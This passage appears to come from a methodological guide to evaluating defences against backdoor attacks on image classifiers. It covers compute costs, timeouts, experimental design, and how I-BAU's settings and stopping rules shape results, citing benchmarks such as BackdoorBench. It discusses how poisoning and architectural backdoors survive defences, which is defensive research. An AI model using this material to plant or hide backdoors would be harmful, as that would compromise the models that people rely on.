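| Neural Cleanse | 384.92 | 1,864.96 | A separate trigger search for every class |
| DeepInspect | 394.38 | 472.21 | Training an extra network to generate triggers |
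| TABOR | 1,123.31 | 3,529.70 | A separate trigger search for every class |

In the table, the fastest baseline took 6.6 times as long as I-BAU on CIFAR-10 and 10.1 times as long on GTSRB. These figures do not support the statement in the same paper's abstract that I-BAU is more than 13 times faster than the most efficient baseline.

Even these ratios are doubtful. Fine-Pruning's listed time on GTSRB is 83.78 seconds, but it never brought ASR below 40% in the paper's one-trigger tests on that dataset, so that can't be the time it took to reach 20%. On CIFAR-10, it brought ASR below 20% against only one of the seven triggers. Neural attention distillation brought ASR below 20% on GTSRB, but it left models with clean accuracy between 10% and 48%. A fair comparison of speed would cover only the repairs that worked and state how many did.

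The comparison also assumes that I-BAU stops after about one round. Attention distillation needs 60 epochs and a round of I-BAU needs five, a ratio of 12, which is close to the measured ratios of 11.7 and 10.1. I-BAU would therefore take as long as attention distillation after about 12 rounds. At 7.84 seconds a round, the 100 rounds used for the GTSRB results would take about 13 minutes, roughly ten times as long as attention distillation. A real defender can't see ASR, so they can't stop when it drops below 20%. An evaluator should budget for the number of rounds they will run.

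Later timings also point to minutes rather than seconds. Zhu and colleagues found that BI-BAU took slightly longer than I-BAU and SAU, though within the same order of magnitude. Over 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, BI-BAU took 418 seconds on a ResNet-18 and 947 seconds on a vision transformer, compared with 308 and 578 seconds for standard adversarial training. Switching to the vision transformer more than doubled BI-BAU's running time, a bigger difference than that between BI-BAU and standard adversarial training on either architecture. The fastest baselines prune suspicious parts of the network. One of them, CLP, took about 2 seconds but left an average ASR of 55.13%.

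Running times carry over poorly to other hardware and datasets. The I-BAU experiments used NVIDIA TITAN Xp cards, and the same repairs needed more rounds on two other models of graphics card. Neural Cleanse took about 40 seconds per class on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. At that rate it would need more than two hours for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet and about 11 hours for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, before any allowance for larger images. Abad and colleagues found that only about 5% of defence papers report running time. A few timed runs on the evaluator's own machine give a better estimate than any published figure.

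### Memory

A run that does not fit in memory fails no matter how many hours the evaluator has. I-BAU has an advantage here because its memory use does not grow with the length of its search. The I-BAU paper reports that computing the correction takes at most about twice the memory of an ordinary gradient.

Methods that differentiate through the whole search path probably need T times the memory of one gradient, where T is the number of search steps per round, because they can delete the record of each round once it has updated the weights. The I-BAU paper gives a factor of K × T, where K is the number of rounds, which is probably too high. With five search steps, I-BAU would perhaps reduce memory use by a factor of two or three, which matters for a large vision transformer but hardly at all for a small network on CIFAR-10.

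Large datasets can also require too much memory. Some of the runs by Abad and colleagues failed after using more than 300 GB. BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, partly addresses this with an option to keep poisoned images on disk instead of in memory.

### What large evaluations have cost

Abad and colleagues give the most useful public figure for the compute a whole evaluation needs. They ran 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four architectures and four poisoning rates, plus controls with no attack. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about 1.46 hours each on average.

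That average covers only GPU time on successful runs that the team reported. It excludes timed-out runs, mistakes and the work of getting the code running, as well as all runs of Neural Cleanse and of Unicorn, another method that looks for triggers. The reported runs used about 78% of the team's computing credits, and the whole study used all of them. If credits are proportional to GPU time, the study used closer to 218 days of GPU time, or 1.87 hours for each successful run. This estimate is approximate, partly because the MNIST runs used a separate cluster.

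The average also combines very different jobs. Some of the 15 defences act during training, so running them includes training a model. Abad and colleagues do not separate training time from repair time for the others. MNIST runs presumably take far less compute than ImageNet-1K runs, and they report using the credits mainly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K.

BackdoorBench is larger. Wu and colleagues list 12 attacks, 16 defences, five poisoning rates, four architectures and four datasets, which give 15,360 combinations, and they report 11,492 of them. At 1.46 hours each, the reported combinations would take about 700 days, though the real figure is probably lower because the largest dataset is Tiny ImageNet.

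Wu and colleagues do not explain the 3,868 missing combinations, and their paper has a blank where the planned total should be. Some combinations were probably impossible, because three of the pruning defences in BackdoorBench rely on batch normalisation, which two of the four architectures do not use. If all three were among the 16 defences tested, that would rule out 1,440 combinations.

Clean-label attacks create other gaps because they alter only images of the target class. One class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet, so these attacks can't reach a 5% or 10% poisoning rate on either dataset, or 1% on Tiny ImageNet. This would rule out 320 combinations for each clean-label attack. Even with three such attacks, the two causes together explain at most 2,400 of the missing combinations. The rest may be runs that failed or were never started.

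By July 2024 Wu and colleagues had implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences in the benchmark. Testing every combination on the same architectures, datasets and poisoning rates would take 51,200 evaluations, but the number reported was still 11,492.

### Pricing an example

Suppose an evaluator wants to test one defence against eight attacks on four architectures and three datasets, at four poisoning rates, with three random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, so three seeds mean three separately trained models for each combination of the other settings.

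8 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 1,152 runs

At 1.46 hours per run, the grid would take 1,682 hours, or about 70 days on one GPU. A budget of 350 GPU-hours is enough for about 240 runs, roughly a fifth of the grid. If mistakes and set-up take the same share of the compute as they did for Abad and colleagues, it is enough for about 187 runs.

The full cost depends on how the evaluator organises the work:

total = m × (t + r × D) + tuning

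Here m is the number of poisoned models, t is the time to train one, D is the time to run every defence once on one model, and r is the number of times each defence runs on the same model. The published average does not separate training from repair, so we assume, for illustration, that training takes 1.16 hours and each repair takes 0.30 hours.

| Plan | GPU-hours | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| One defence on 1,152 models | 1,682 | 70 |
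| Four defences, with new models trained for each | 6,728 | 280 |
| Four defences on the same stored models | 2,719 | 113 |
| The same, with five settings of each defence on every model | 8,248 | 344 |
| The same, with the four extra settings tried on only 12 models | 2,776 | 116 |
| One defence, run three times on each of 384 models | 791 | 33 |

Sharing the models cuts the compute time for adding three baselines from 210 days to 43. The models need little storage. A ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights and takes up about 47 MB, so 1,152 of them would fit in 54 GB. Sharing also makes the comparison fairer, because every defence is tested on the same backdoors.

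The compute needed for tuning is the easiest to underestimate. Trying five settings on every model triples the total compute. Trying the extra settings on only a dozen models, one for each pairing of architecture and dataset, adds about two days, but assumes that the settings chosen on those models suit the others.

The last row saves compute by repeating only the repair. This would show how much the defence's results vary on a given model, but not how much they vary between models trained in the same way. Measuring both requires repeating the training too, which takes more compute. Abad and colleagues repeated a single cell ten times. Repeating every cell ten times would have taken them more than 1,700 days.

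Controls with no attack add few runs, because an unpoisoned model has no attack or poisoning rate to vary. The example needs 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 of them, which would take about 53 hours for one defence. Their running times need to be measured separately, because Abad and colleagues found that some defences ran faster on unpoisoned models and others ran slower.

The budget of 350 hours is enough for one defence on 240 models, or for four defences on 148 models, which makes 592 repairs. If someone else has already trained the models, it is enough for more than 1,100 repairs.

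BackdoorBench's model zoo makes the last option possible for some cells. Users choose a dataset, architecture, attack, defence and poisoning rate, then download the poisoned data and the trained model. They can also download the models that each defence produced, so an evaluator may not need to run the baselines. However, the stored baselines use BackdoorBench's settings, so comparing them with a defence that the evaluator has tuned would be unfair. A single download also doesn't show how results vary between training runs.

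The model zoo also lacks some attacks. The January 2024 edition of BackdoorBench implemented 16, including BadNets, Blended, SIG, Refool, WaNet and the input-aware attack, but not Narcissus or Adap-Blend. In the 2026 tests, Narcissus beat I-BAU more completely than any other attack did. An evaluator who used only the downloadable models from that edition would have missed this attack.

The average run time also hides large differences between cells. One epoch on Tiny ImageNet covers twice as many images as one on CIFAR-10, each with four times as many pixels, so it takes roughly eight times as much compute on a convolutional network of the same design. Suppose runs in the example take 0.40 hours on two of the datasets and 3.58 hours on the third, which still averages 1.46 hours. Dropping the third dataset would cut the grid to 768 runs and 307 hours, which would fit the budget. The results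 would look complete but include no evidence from the dataset where defences are most likely to fail. The choice of which 240 runs to do therefore depends on the evidence they would provide as well as the compute they need.

### Timeouts and missing cells

Abad and colleagues stopped many runs that took too long. Three defences did not finish within ten hours in some settings, and several runs on ImageNet-1K hit limits of 10 or 24 hours. A run stopped at ten hours uses as much compute time as seven average runs and produces no result. Ten such runs would use 100 of the 350 hours in the example and leave enough for only about 171 completed runs.

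Timeouts also distort the results. Large datasets cause timeouts, and many defences do worst on them, so the missing cells are mostly hard ones. Averaging only the cells that finished will usually make a slow defence look better than it is. In this invented example, two defences are each tested on ten cells, six easy and four hard.

| Defence | ASR on six easy cells | ASR on four hard cells | Average over finished cells |
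|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 19% |
| B | 10% | Timed out | 10% |

Defence B has the better average ASR, although A did better in every cell that both finished and B produced no result in the other four. If the backdoors had an ASR of 98% before defence, B's true average is between 6% (if its unfinished repairs would have worked perfectly) and 45% (if they would have done nothing). For someone who needs a repaired model within the time limit, 45% is the right figure, because an unfinished repair leaves the backdoor in place.

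An evaluator can avoid most of this by setting one time limit for all defences in advance, comparing two defences on the cells that both finished, and reporting the number of unfinished cells with each average. The comparison on shared cells is fair to both defences but covers only the easier part of the grid, so it needs a second average beside it that counts timeouts as failures.

Abad and colleagues left missing cells out of their averages, and some of their ImageNet-1K results seem to rest on very few runs. Two defences, neural attention distillation and Reback, ended with an average clean accuracy of 0.1%, the score of a model that puts every image in the same one of 1,000 classes. Such a model has an ASR of 100% if that class is the attacker's target and 0% if it isn't. The average ASRs for these defences at different poisoning rates included 42.9%, 57.1% and 62.5%, which are 3/7, 4/7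 and 5/8. Each average therefore probably covers only seven or eight runs, when three working attacks on four architectures should give 12. All of these models were useless, so an average ASR of 57.1% is not evidence that the defence half worked.

Cells where the attack never worked cause the opposite problem, because their low ASR looks like a success for the defence. Abad and colleagues found that, with no defence, the Narcissus and AdvDoor attacks had average ASRs below 6% on MNIST and below 2% on ImageNet-1K. These were four of their 15 pairings of attack and dataset, and they left some of the results out of their figures for this reason. If an evaluator kept them in, a defence that did nothing would appear to have stopped two of the five attacks on those datasets.

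Measuring ASR straight after training takes one pass over the test images. The evaluator can then drop or strengthen failed attacks before running any defence, and avoid spending compute on repairs, tuning and baselines for models that have no working backdoor.

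## Choosing which attacks, architectures and datasets to run

The evaluator in the example has enough compute for about 240 of 1,152 runs. Which runs to choose depends on whether they want to estimate the defence's average performance or find a case where it fails.

Estimating a defence's average performance requires cells that represent the whole grid of attacks, architectures and datasets, chosen before any results come in. A search for failures should target the cells where the defence looks weakest, using each result to choose the next cell. One clear failure disproves the claim that a defence stops every attack, however good its average is. But including cells chosen because they looked bad distorts the average. If 96 representative runs leave an average ASR of 15% and 108 runs on suspicious cells leave 60%, pooling them gives 39%, which describes neither group. The two sets of runs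 should therefore be planned and reported separately.

An attack author has the same two aims as a defence author, but their grid contains defences instead of attacks. They should look for a defence that removes their backdoor.

### What defence papers usually run

Abad and colleagues surveyed the attacks, datasets and models tested in 183 papers. Most defences were tested against one to five attacks on three datasets, with one to three types of model. Tests on more than six datasets were rare. CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset, ResNets were the most common models, and BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks. Most of the attacks changed the labels and used visible triggers. The survey dates SIG, the newest of the five most common attacks, to 2021, but Barni and colleagues published it in 2019, so the common attacks may be older than the survey suggests.

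About 73% of the defences in the survey were tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both. The survey's introduction describes the figure this way (as "over 73%"), but its conclusion says that 73% were tested *only* on those two datasets, which can't be right. If it were, no more than 27% of papers could have used three datasets, yet three is the usual number. About 20% of papers used ImageNet-1K, which would leave only 7% for papers that used other datasets but not ImageNet-1K, including those on text.

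Abad and colleagues recommend choosing varied datasets, models and attacks over simply increasing their number. Adding more tests of the same sort would not help much.

### Why one axis can't be varied alone

In backdoor tests the settings interact, even before anyone runs a defence. Changing one setting at a time from a standard cell, such as BadNets on a ResNet with CIFAR-10, saves compute but assumes that each setting has a separate effect. The table shows the ASR that Abad and colleagues measured on undefended CIFAR-100 models, averaged over poisoning rates. DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

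| Attack | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.33% | 97.41% | 98.04% | 98.93% |
| Blended | 49.62% | 51.24% | 37.02% | 99.46% |
| Narcissus | 82.39% | 83.96% | 61.29% | 47.19% |
| WaNet | 45.29% | 47.87% | 34.15% | 45.50% |

Blended was much stronger on the transformer than on the convolutional networks, and Narcissus was weaker. Narcissus therefore ranks above Blended on ResNet-18 but below it on the transformer, which an evaluator who tested only ResNet-18 would miss. A defence that left Blended with a 37% attack success rate on VGG-19 would not have weakened the attack.

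How well a defence works also depends on the architecture. Trap and Replace tries to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces. On CIFAR-100, it left an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121 and about 51% on ViT-B/16. Differences in attack strength probably don't explain the gap, because the five attacks in the study had an average ASR of about 75% on undefended DenseNet models and 77% on undefended transformers.

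Changing the dataset can reverse the ranking of defences. Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the training data before training, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K in these tests. It kept about 71% clean accuracy with an attack success rate (ASR) of at most about 1%. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was only 9–13%. Neural attention distillation kept more than 60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only 0.1% on ImageNet-1K. The defences were run at default settings, so tuning might narrow the gaps.

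A score based only on ASR can miss these reversals. Abad and colleagues measured how much each defence's ASR varied between datasets, and I-BAU was among the three most consistent. But it kept ASR low on ImageNet-1K by reducing clean accuracy to about 2%, which the score didn't penalise.

A higher poisoning rate usually makes an undefended attack stronger, but Wu and colleagues found that the ASR remaining after several defences rose and then fell as the rate increased. These defences were plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, attention distillation and Neural Cleanse, all of which fine-tune the model on clean data. Before repair, a model poisoned at 5% classified 99% of the clean set correctly, while one poisoned at 10% classified only 92% correctly. The second model had more errors to correct, so fine-tuning changed it more. Someone who tests such a defence only at 1% and 10% could miss its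 worst results, which occur at rates in between.

Anti-backdoor learning has a sharper threshold in poisoning rate. It isolates 500 training images that the model learns unusually fast. Against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, none of those images were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, and all of them were when it was 10%.

Average ASR can fall at higher poisoning rates because the averages cover different attacks. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Abad and colleagues, the average ASR after attention distillation fell from 33.2% at a 1% poisoning rate to 20.5% at 5%. Narcissus, one of the hardest attacks to remove, can't reach a 5% rate on CIFAR-100, so the 5% average can't have included it. Its absence may explain some of the drop.

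An evaluator also can't run only the hardest attacks and assume that easier ones will fail. Abad and colleagues warn against this, noting that a defence based on clustering the training data left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. This is weak evidence, because that defence did badly in general. Pang, Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence in *TROJANZOO*, a 2020 benchmark of 12 attacks and 15 defences. They found that defences which filter suspicious inputs were more likely to catch attacks with a higher ASR, so an attack that is strong against an undefended model can still be easy to stop.

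### Picking attacks by kind

Wu and colleagues sort 16 attacks by seven properties:

- whether the attacker controls the training or only adds data
- whether people can see the trigger
- whether it covers part of the image or all of it
- whether it adds something to the pixels or transforms them
- whether it is the same for every image
- whether it is static or dynamic
- whether the labels stay correct

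The 16 attacks have only 12 different combinations of these seven properties. WaNet, LIRA and BppAttack share one combination, and Blended and the low-frequency attack share another. Testing all five would therefore cover only two kinds of attack.

The classification does not fully predict how an attack will respond to a defence. In some tests, I-BAU left quite different ASRs for Blended and the low-frequency attack, though the two match on every property. The classification also omits how well a trigger hides inside the network. According to Abad and colleagues, people can notice Adap-Blend's trigger but it is hidden in the model's internal features, whereas WaNet's is hard for people to notice but shows up in those features.

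The eight attacks introduced at the start are a reasonable set because together they vary every property on the list, and Adap-Blend also makes poisoned inputs hard to tell from clean ones by their features. If the budget allows only four, BadNets, Blended, WaNet and Narcissus would keep most of this variety.

A model can also contain several backdoors at once. In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues planted up to seven in one model and lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. On GTSRB, a single-pixel trigger failed on its own but succeeded more than 90% of the time when the other attacks were present. The best existing defence on CIFAR-10 left three attacks intact. Neural Cleanse is particularly vulnerable to multiple backdoors because it looks for a class with an unusually small trigger, and none stands out if many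 classes have small triggers.

The defences in that study mostly filter the training data, so the results don't show how well I-BAU or its successors would perform. The I-BAU paper's test with seven triggers suggests that they can handle several triggers in one model, with some loss of accuracy. A model with several triggers is useful to an evaluator with little compute because repairing it once gives an ASR for every trigger. It can't replace separate tests, since the backdoors may strengthen one another, or removing one may help remove the rest.

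*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reviews attacks that put the backdoor in a hidden branch of the network's design rather than in its weights. In one experiment it describes, researchers reset all the weights and retrained the model on clean ImageNet data. The architectural backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with under 2% for BadNets. Unlearning, unlike clean retraining, shows the model trigger-like inputs, so later layers might learn to cancel the branch. But a defence that changes only weights can't remove it. Unless an evaluation is meant to support a claim about these attacks, it is better to state that they are excluded than to use runs on them.

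The example grid omits two other axes, and these omissions also need stating. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues) varies how the attacker plants the backdoor, because high accuracy on standard benchmarks may not carry over to real cases. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) adds noise in the images and labels.

### A plan for the first 132 runs

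The full grid has 8 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 384 cells before repeats. Pairing each attack with each architecture once takes only 32 cells. The evaluator can rotate the datasets and poisoning rates through those cells so that each attack is tested on every dataset and at every rate.

Agricultural researchers have long used this idea in the Latin square, which assigns treatments to a grid of plots so that each appears exactly once in every row and column. BYU-Idaho's *Latin Square* shows a forestry experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher designed this way, laid out on a Welsh hillside in 1929. For more factors, *Hyper-Graeco-Latin square designs*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a 16-run layout for five factors of four levels each. The example has eight attacks and only three datasets, so it needs a modified layout.

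In the table below, the number in each cell is a poisoning level from 1 to 4.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | GTSRB, 1 | CIFAR-10, 2 | Tiny ImageNet, 3 | GTSRB, 4 |
| Blended | CIFAR-10, 4 | Tiny ImageNet, 1 | GTSRB, 2 | CIFAR-10, 3 |
| SIG | Tiny ImageNet, 3 | GTSRB, 4 | CIFAR-10, 1 | Tiny ImageNet, 2 |
| Refool | GTSRB, 2 | CIFAR-10, 3 | Tiny ImageNet, 4 | GTSRB, 1 |
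| Input-aware | CIFAR-10, 1 | Tiny ImageNet, 2 | GTSRB, 3 | CIFAR-10, 4 |
| WaNet | Tiny ImageNet, 4 | GTSRB, 1 | CIFAR-10, 2 | Tiny ImageNet, 3 |
| Narcissus | GTSRB, 3 | CIFAR-10, 4 | Tiny ImageNet, 1 | GTSRB, 2 |
| Adap-Blend | CIFAR-10, 2 | Tiny ImageNet, 3 | GTSRB, 4 | CIFAR-10, 1 |

The four poisoning levels are 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set for most attacks, and 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the target class for the clean-label attacks (SIG, Refool and Narcissus). The two scales give the same number of poisoned images on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet the top clean-label level is only 500 images. Poisoning the whole target class also leaves the model no clean examples of it, which can make a backdoor easier to remove, so the evaluator may prefer a lower top level for these attacks.

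Some combinations of attack, architecture and dataset may need adjusting. Alex and colleagues ran Narcissus only on CIFAR-10 because its trigger is hard to compute when images differ in size, as they do in GTSRB. Resizing the images to 32 × 32 pixels first, as Wu and colleagues do, should avoid the problem.

With three seeds, the plan takes 96 runs. The evaluator should shuffle the attacks, architectures and levels before fixing the table, and then run the cells in random order, as NIST advises. Otherwise the evaluator could, even unintentionally, put the hardest attack in the easiest cells.

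The 32 cells include every pair of settings, such as Blended with Tiny ImageNet or VGG-19 with the lowest rate. If the defence always fails against one attack on one architecture, the plan will include at least one cell where that happens. The failure would affect only 12 of the 384 cells, and 32 cells drawn at random would miss all 12 about 35% of the time.

Software testers have also long used the method of covering every pair. NIST reports that one or two parameters caused most of the software failures it studied, and that combinations of three or more caused progressively fewer. But it warns that testing all pairs is not enough, and recommends covering every combination of four to six parameters to come close to exhaustive testing. With four factors, that means running all 384 cells. Neural networks may not fail in the same way as ordinary software, and the plan includes only a third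 of the combinations of attack, architecture and dataset. If all 32 cells passed and behaved like a random sample, the defence could still fail in up to about 9% of the grid, or 34 cells.

Another 36 runs go to the no-attack controls, which should be run in full rather than as a fraction because the damage a defence does depends on the architecture and dataset together. Attention distillation left unpoisoned CIFAR-100 models with an average clean accuracy of 68.3%, compared with about 80% without a defence. Without controls, an evaluator might blame such a loss on the backdoor. Controls can also give a baseline ASR for every trigger without extra repairs, since the evaluator only has to add each trigger to the test images.

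### What the plan can't separate

Running so few cells makes some explanations impossible to tell apart. In an invented example with two attacks, two architectures and two datasets, the evaluator runs four of the eight cells.

| Attack | Architecture | Dataset | ASR after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | ResNet-18 | Large | 5% |
| BadNets | ViT-B/16 | Small | 5% |
| Narcissus | ResNet-18 | Small | 5% |
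| Narcissus | ViT-B/16 | Large | 85% |

The dataset, attack and architecture all seem to have the same large effect, since the average ASR is 45% on the large dataset and 5% on the small one, 45% for Narcissus and 5% for BadNets, and 45% for the transformer and 5% for the ResNet. The defence might fail whenever Narcissus is used on the transformer, whenever Narcissus is used on a large dataset, or whenever the transformer is trained on a large dataset. All three explanations fit the four results equally well, so statisticians call these effects confounded.

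Full grids can be wasteful because single factors and pairs usually matter more than complicated combinations, according to *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), a review of ways to find the few factors that matter. However, if you run only part of the grid, the remaining effects can't be estimated independently of one another. An unrepeated Latin square also assumes that interactions with the rows and columns are negligible, according to the University of Southampton, but the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K results show that they are not negligible in backdoor tests.

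A design's resolution measures how well it avoids this problem. According to the statistics company SAS, a resolution 3 design handles many factors in few runs but gives no protection against interactions. A resolution 5 design separates the effects of individual factors and all pairwise interactions. For the example grid, that would take at least 93 cells, or 279 runs with three seeds, which is more than the budget allows. The 32-cell plan can therefore give an overall average and show where to look next, but it can't support a statement such as "the defence is 20 points worse on transformers" without further runs.

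An evaluator who finds the rotation awkward could choose cells at random and lose little accuracy in the average. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) simulated eight on/off factors with 64 samples and found a mean squared error of 0.14 for a careful fractional design and 0.16 for a random one. But careful design matters more with fewer samples, as is the case here. The paper also found that choosing later experiments based on earlier results can beat a fixed fraction, which is a good reason not to commit the whole budget at the start.

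### Spending the other 108 runs

The main plan and the controls use 132 of the 240 runs. One way to divide the rest is:

| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Finding the cause of failure in the four weakest cells | 48 |
| Models with several backdoors, one per architecture | 12 |
| Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence | 48 |

For each weak cell, the evaluator runs four new cells, each with one setting changed. Suppose the defence fails against SIG on VGG-19 with GTSRB at level 4. One new cell would change the attack, another the architecture, another the dataset, and the last would lower the rate, with three seeds each. If the failure disappears only when the attack or the architecture changes, the problem is the pairing of SIG with VGG-19. If the failure persists through all four changes, the problem is much wider. If fewer than four cells are weak, the evaluator can use the spare runs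 for the attacker-aware tests.

It is safer to budget this reserve in hours than in runs. With the earlier illustrative run times of 3.58 hours on Tiny ImageNet and 0.40 on the other datasets, about 164 of the 350 hours would be left. That is enough for 108 runs in an average mixture but only 45 on Tiny ImageNet, where the weak cells may well be. Mistakes also reduce the reserve. If they cut the total to 187 runs, only 55 remain in reserve, and dropping to two seeds in the main plan and controls would raise this to 99.

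### When small datasets mislead

Testing everything on CIFAR-10 first and taking only the promising cases further can save compute, since a CIFAR-10 run can take a fraction of the compute of a Tiny ImageNet run. If a defence fails against Blended on CIFAR-10, that is enough to disprove the claim that it works in general. However, a pass on CIFAR-10 is only weak evidence that the defence will work on larger datasets. Wu and colleagues found that adversarial neuron pruning did very well on three datasets of small images but much worse on Tiny ImageNet.

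A defence that fails on a small dataset may still work on a large one. Screening defences on CIFAR-100 would have ruled out Metasift, the only one that worked on ImageNet-1K. A poor screening result can therefore limit claims about how generally a defence works, but it shouldn't exclude the defence from a comparison on larger data.

Screening can also mislead about attacks. Wu and colleagues found that a BadNets model trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch in the top left corner also responded to a patch in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. This pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100. Before dropping an attack that seems redundant, an evaluator should check a few cells on the larger dataset to see whether the attacks keep the same order.

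Small datasets are good for finding bugs, checking that attacks work and timing the code, but the main plan still needs its ten Tiny ImageNet cells.

### Stopping early without hiding failures

The simplest protection against running out of budget is to run every cell with one seed before starting the next seed. After 32 runs the evaluator has one result for every cell, and after 64 they have two. If the budget runs out halfway through the third seed, the first two are still complete, and because the runs are in random order, the missing ones are not mainly the hard ones.

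Stopping because of bad results is riskier. Suppose the 22 cells on the two smaller datasets average an ASR of 8%, and the first three Tiny ImageNet cells come out at 95%. The evaluator concludes that the defence doesn't work there and skips the other seven. The average over finished cells is 18%. If the skipped cells would also have come out at 95%, the true average is 35%, so skipping them roughly halves the reported ASR. Filling in the seven skipped cells with the average of the three finished Tiny ImageNet cells brings the figure back to 35%, but the report should note that seven of the values are estimates.

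An early pass is no reason to cancel the remaining seeds, because a cell that passes with one seed may fail with another. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 cell ten times and found that ASR varied a lot for more than half of the defences.

The evaluator can avoid most of these problems by writing down three things before the first run: which cells are in the main plan, what result would end work on a dataset, and how the average will treat cells that never ran. The same rules should apply to every defence, because stopping only the rivals' runs early gives the new defence more chances to do well. Runs in the reserve don't enter the average, so the evaluator can stop them whenever a question has an answer.

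## Settings, stopping points and repeated runs

Two evaluators can run the same cell and get different results, because a label such as "I-BAU against Blended on ResNet-18" doesn't specify how large a perturbation the defence may search for, how fast it changes the weights or when it stops. Any of these choices can determine whether the backdoor survives.

### The settings that matter for I-BAU

The norm bound limits the length of the perturbation that I-BAU searches for, and its default is 10. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* tested bounds of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20 on GTSRB models with the Trojan watermark backdoor, averaging five seeds. It also tried a search limited only by keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. Bounds above the watermark's length of 8.739 removed the backdoor, and smaller ones did worse. Large bounds hardly reduced clean accuracy, so the paper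 recommends them.

This advice is based on one trigger, on a dataset where I-BAU usually raises clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy tends to fall as the repair goes on, so an evaluator should check how much a large bound lowers it there.

A fixed bound also becomes stricter as images get larger, because the length adds up over all the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 10 can change every value by 0.18 in a 32 × 32 colour image, but by only 0.09 in a 64 × 64 image and 0.03 in a 224 × 224 image. At the strength that Wu, Chen and colleagues list for the 2022 edition in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, the SIG wave has a length of about 6.1 on CIFAR-10 and 12.3 on Tiny ImageNet, so a bound of 10 covers the trigger on CIFAR-10 but not on Tiny ImageNet.

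The learning rate for I-BAU varies widely between tests. The I-BAU paper used 0.1 in its main tests on a small VGG network, but 0.0001 against WaNet on PreActResNet18. *Trap and Replace* (2022), which used I-BAU as a baseline, found that the I-BAU paper's settings worked poorly on a small residual network. It tried five learning rates for the perturbation and three for the weights, and the best pair on both of its datasets was 1 for the perturbation and 0.0001 for the weights. Since both papers chose 0.0001 for the weights of a residual network, 0.1 may only suit the small VGG.

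Default settings can also differ between implementations. The example command in the official reds-lab code uses three rounds, K = 5 and a learning rate of 0.001. The documentation for BackdoorBench's own version, *defense.i_bau*, lists defaults of ten rounds and ten solver steps. Taking K as the number of solver steps, a repair takes about 15 passes over the clean set with the first settings and about 100 with the second.

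In the 2024 edition of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues varied one important setting of each defence. I-BAU's setting had little effect on ASR or accuracy, while neural attention distillation and the pruning defences were much more sensitive. But they tested only BadNets and Blended on one network with CIFAR-10, so their finding does not contradict the poor results in *Trap and Replace* on a different network.

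The size of the clean set affects accuracy more clearly than ASR. The table shows I-BAU's results against the Trojan watermark on CIFAR-10.

| Clean images | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83.58% | 3.42% |
| 2,500 | 82.21% | 6.96% |
| 500 | 80.07% | 5.20% |
| 100 | 76.9% | 4.00% |

Accuracy fell steadily as the set shrank, while ASR rose and then fell, which may be noise.

The graphics card also seemed to affect how many rounds I-BAU needed, since some cards took more than others. Rounding differences between cards should shift results in random directions rather than slow every repair, so something else in the set-up may also have differed. Whatever the cause, a number of rounds copied from the paper may be too small on another machine.

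### Three stopping rules in one paper

On CIFAR-10, more rounds of I-BAU usually lower both ASR and clean accuracy, so the result depends on which round the I-BAU paper reports. Its main CIFAR-10 table uses the round where I-BAU's accuracy has fallen to about that of the most effective rival. Against BadNets, for example, I-BAU's result is given at 83.35% accuracy because the most effective rival, TABOR, had 83.78%.

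Comparing two defences at equal accuracy is reasonable, but a defender can't use this rule to decide when to stop. They would have to run all the rivals and know which had worked best, which requires the true trigger. The rule also gives no stopping point if every rival fails. This happened with the all-to-all attack, where no rival met the team's own standard for success and I-BAU's accuracy of 80.34% matched none of theirs.

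The GTSRB results use a different stopping rule, a fixed 100 rounds. The timing results use a third, which stops timing once ASR drops below 20%. The paper's claims about removing backdoors on CIFAR-10, removing them on GTSRB and taking about seven seconds therefore apply to three different versions of the method. An evaluator should use one rule for every result.

### Rules that use only what the defender has

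The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) fine-tunes for five epochs when it tests whether a backdoor survives, on the grounds that fine-tuning for long enough becomes retraining and always removes the backdoor. The evaluator can choose the number using models with known triggers, as long as the final test uses different attacks.

Another rule limits the loss of clean accuracy. The same paper stops pruning once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 5%. The 2022 edition of BackdoorBench allows its two pruning defences a 10% drop relative to the starting accuracy, so a model that starts at 93% may fall to 83.7%, and a Tiny ImageNet model that starts at 57.8% may fall to 52.0%. A limit of ten percentage points would let the second model fall to 47.8%, so the report should say which kind of limit it uses.

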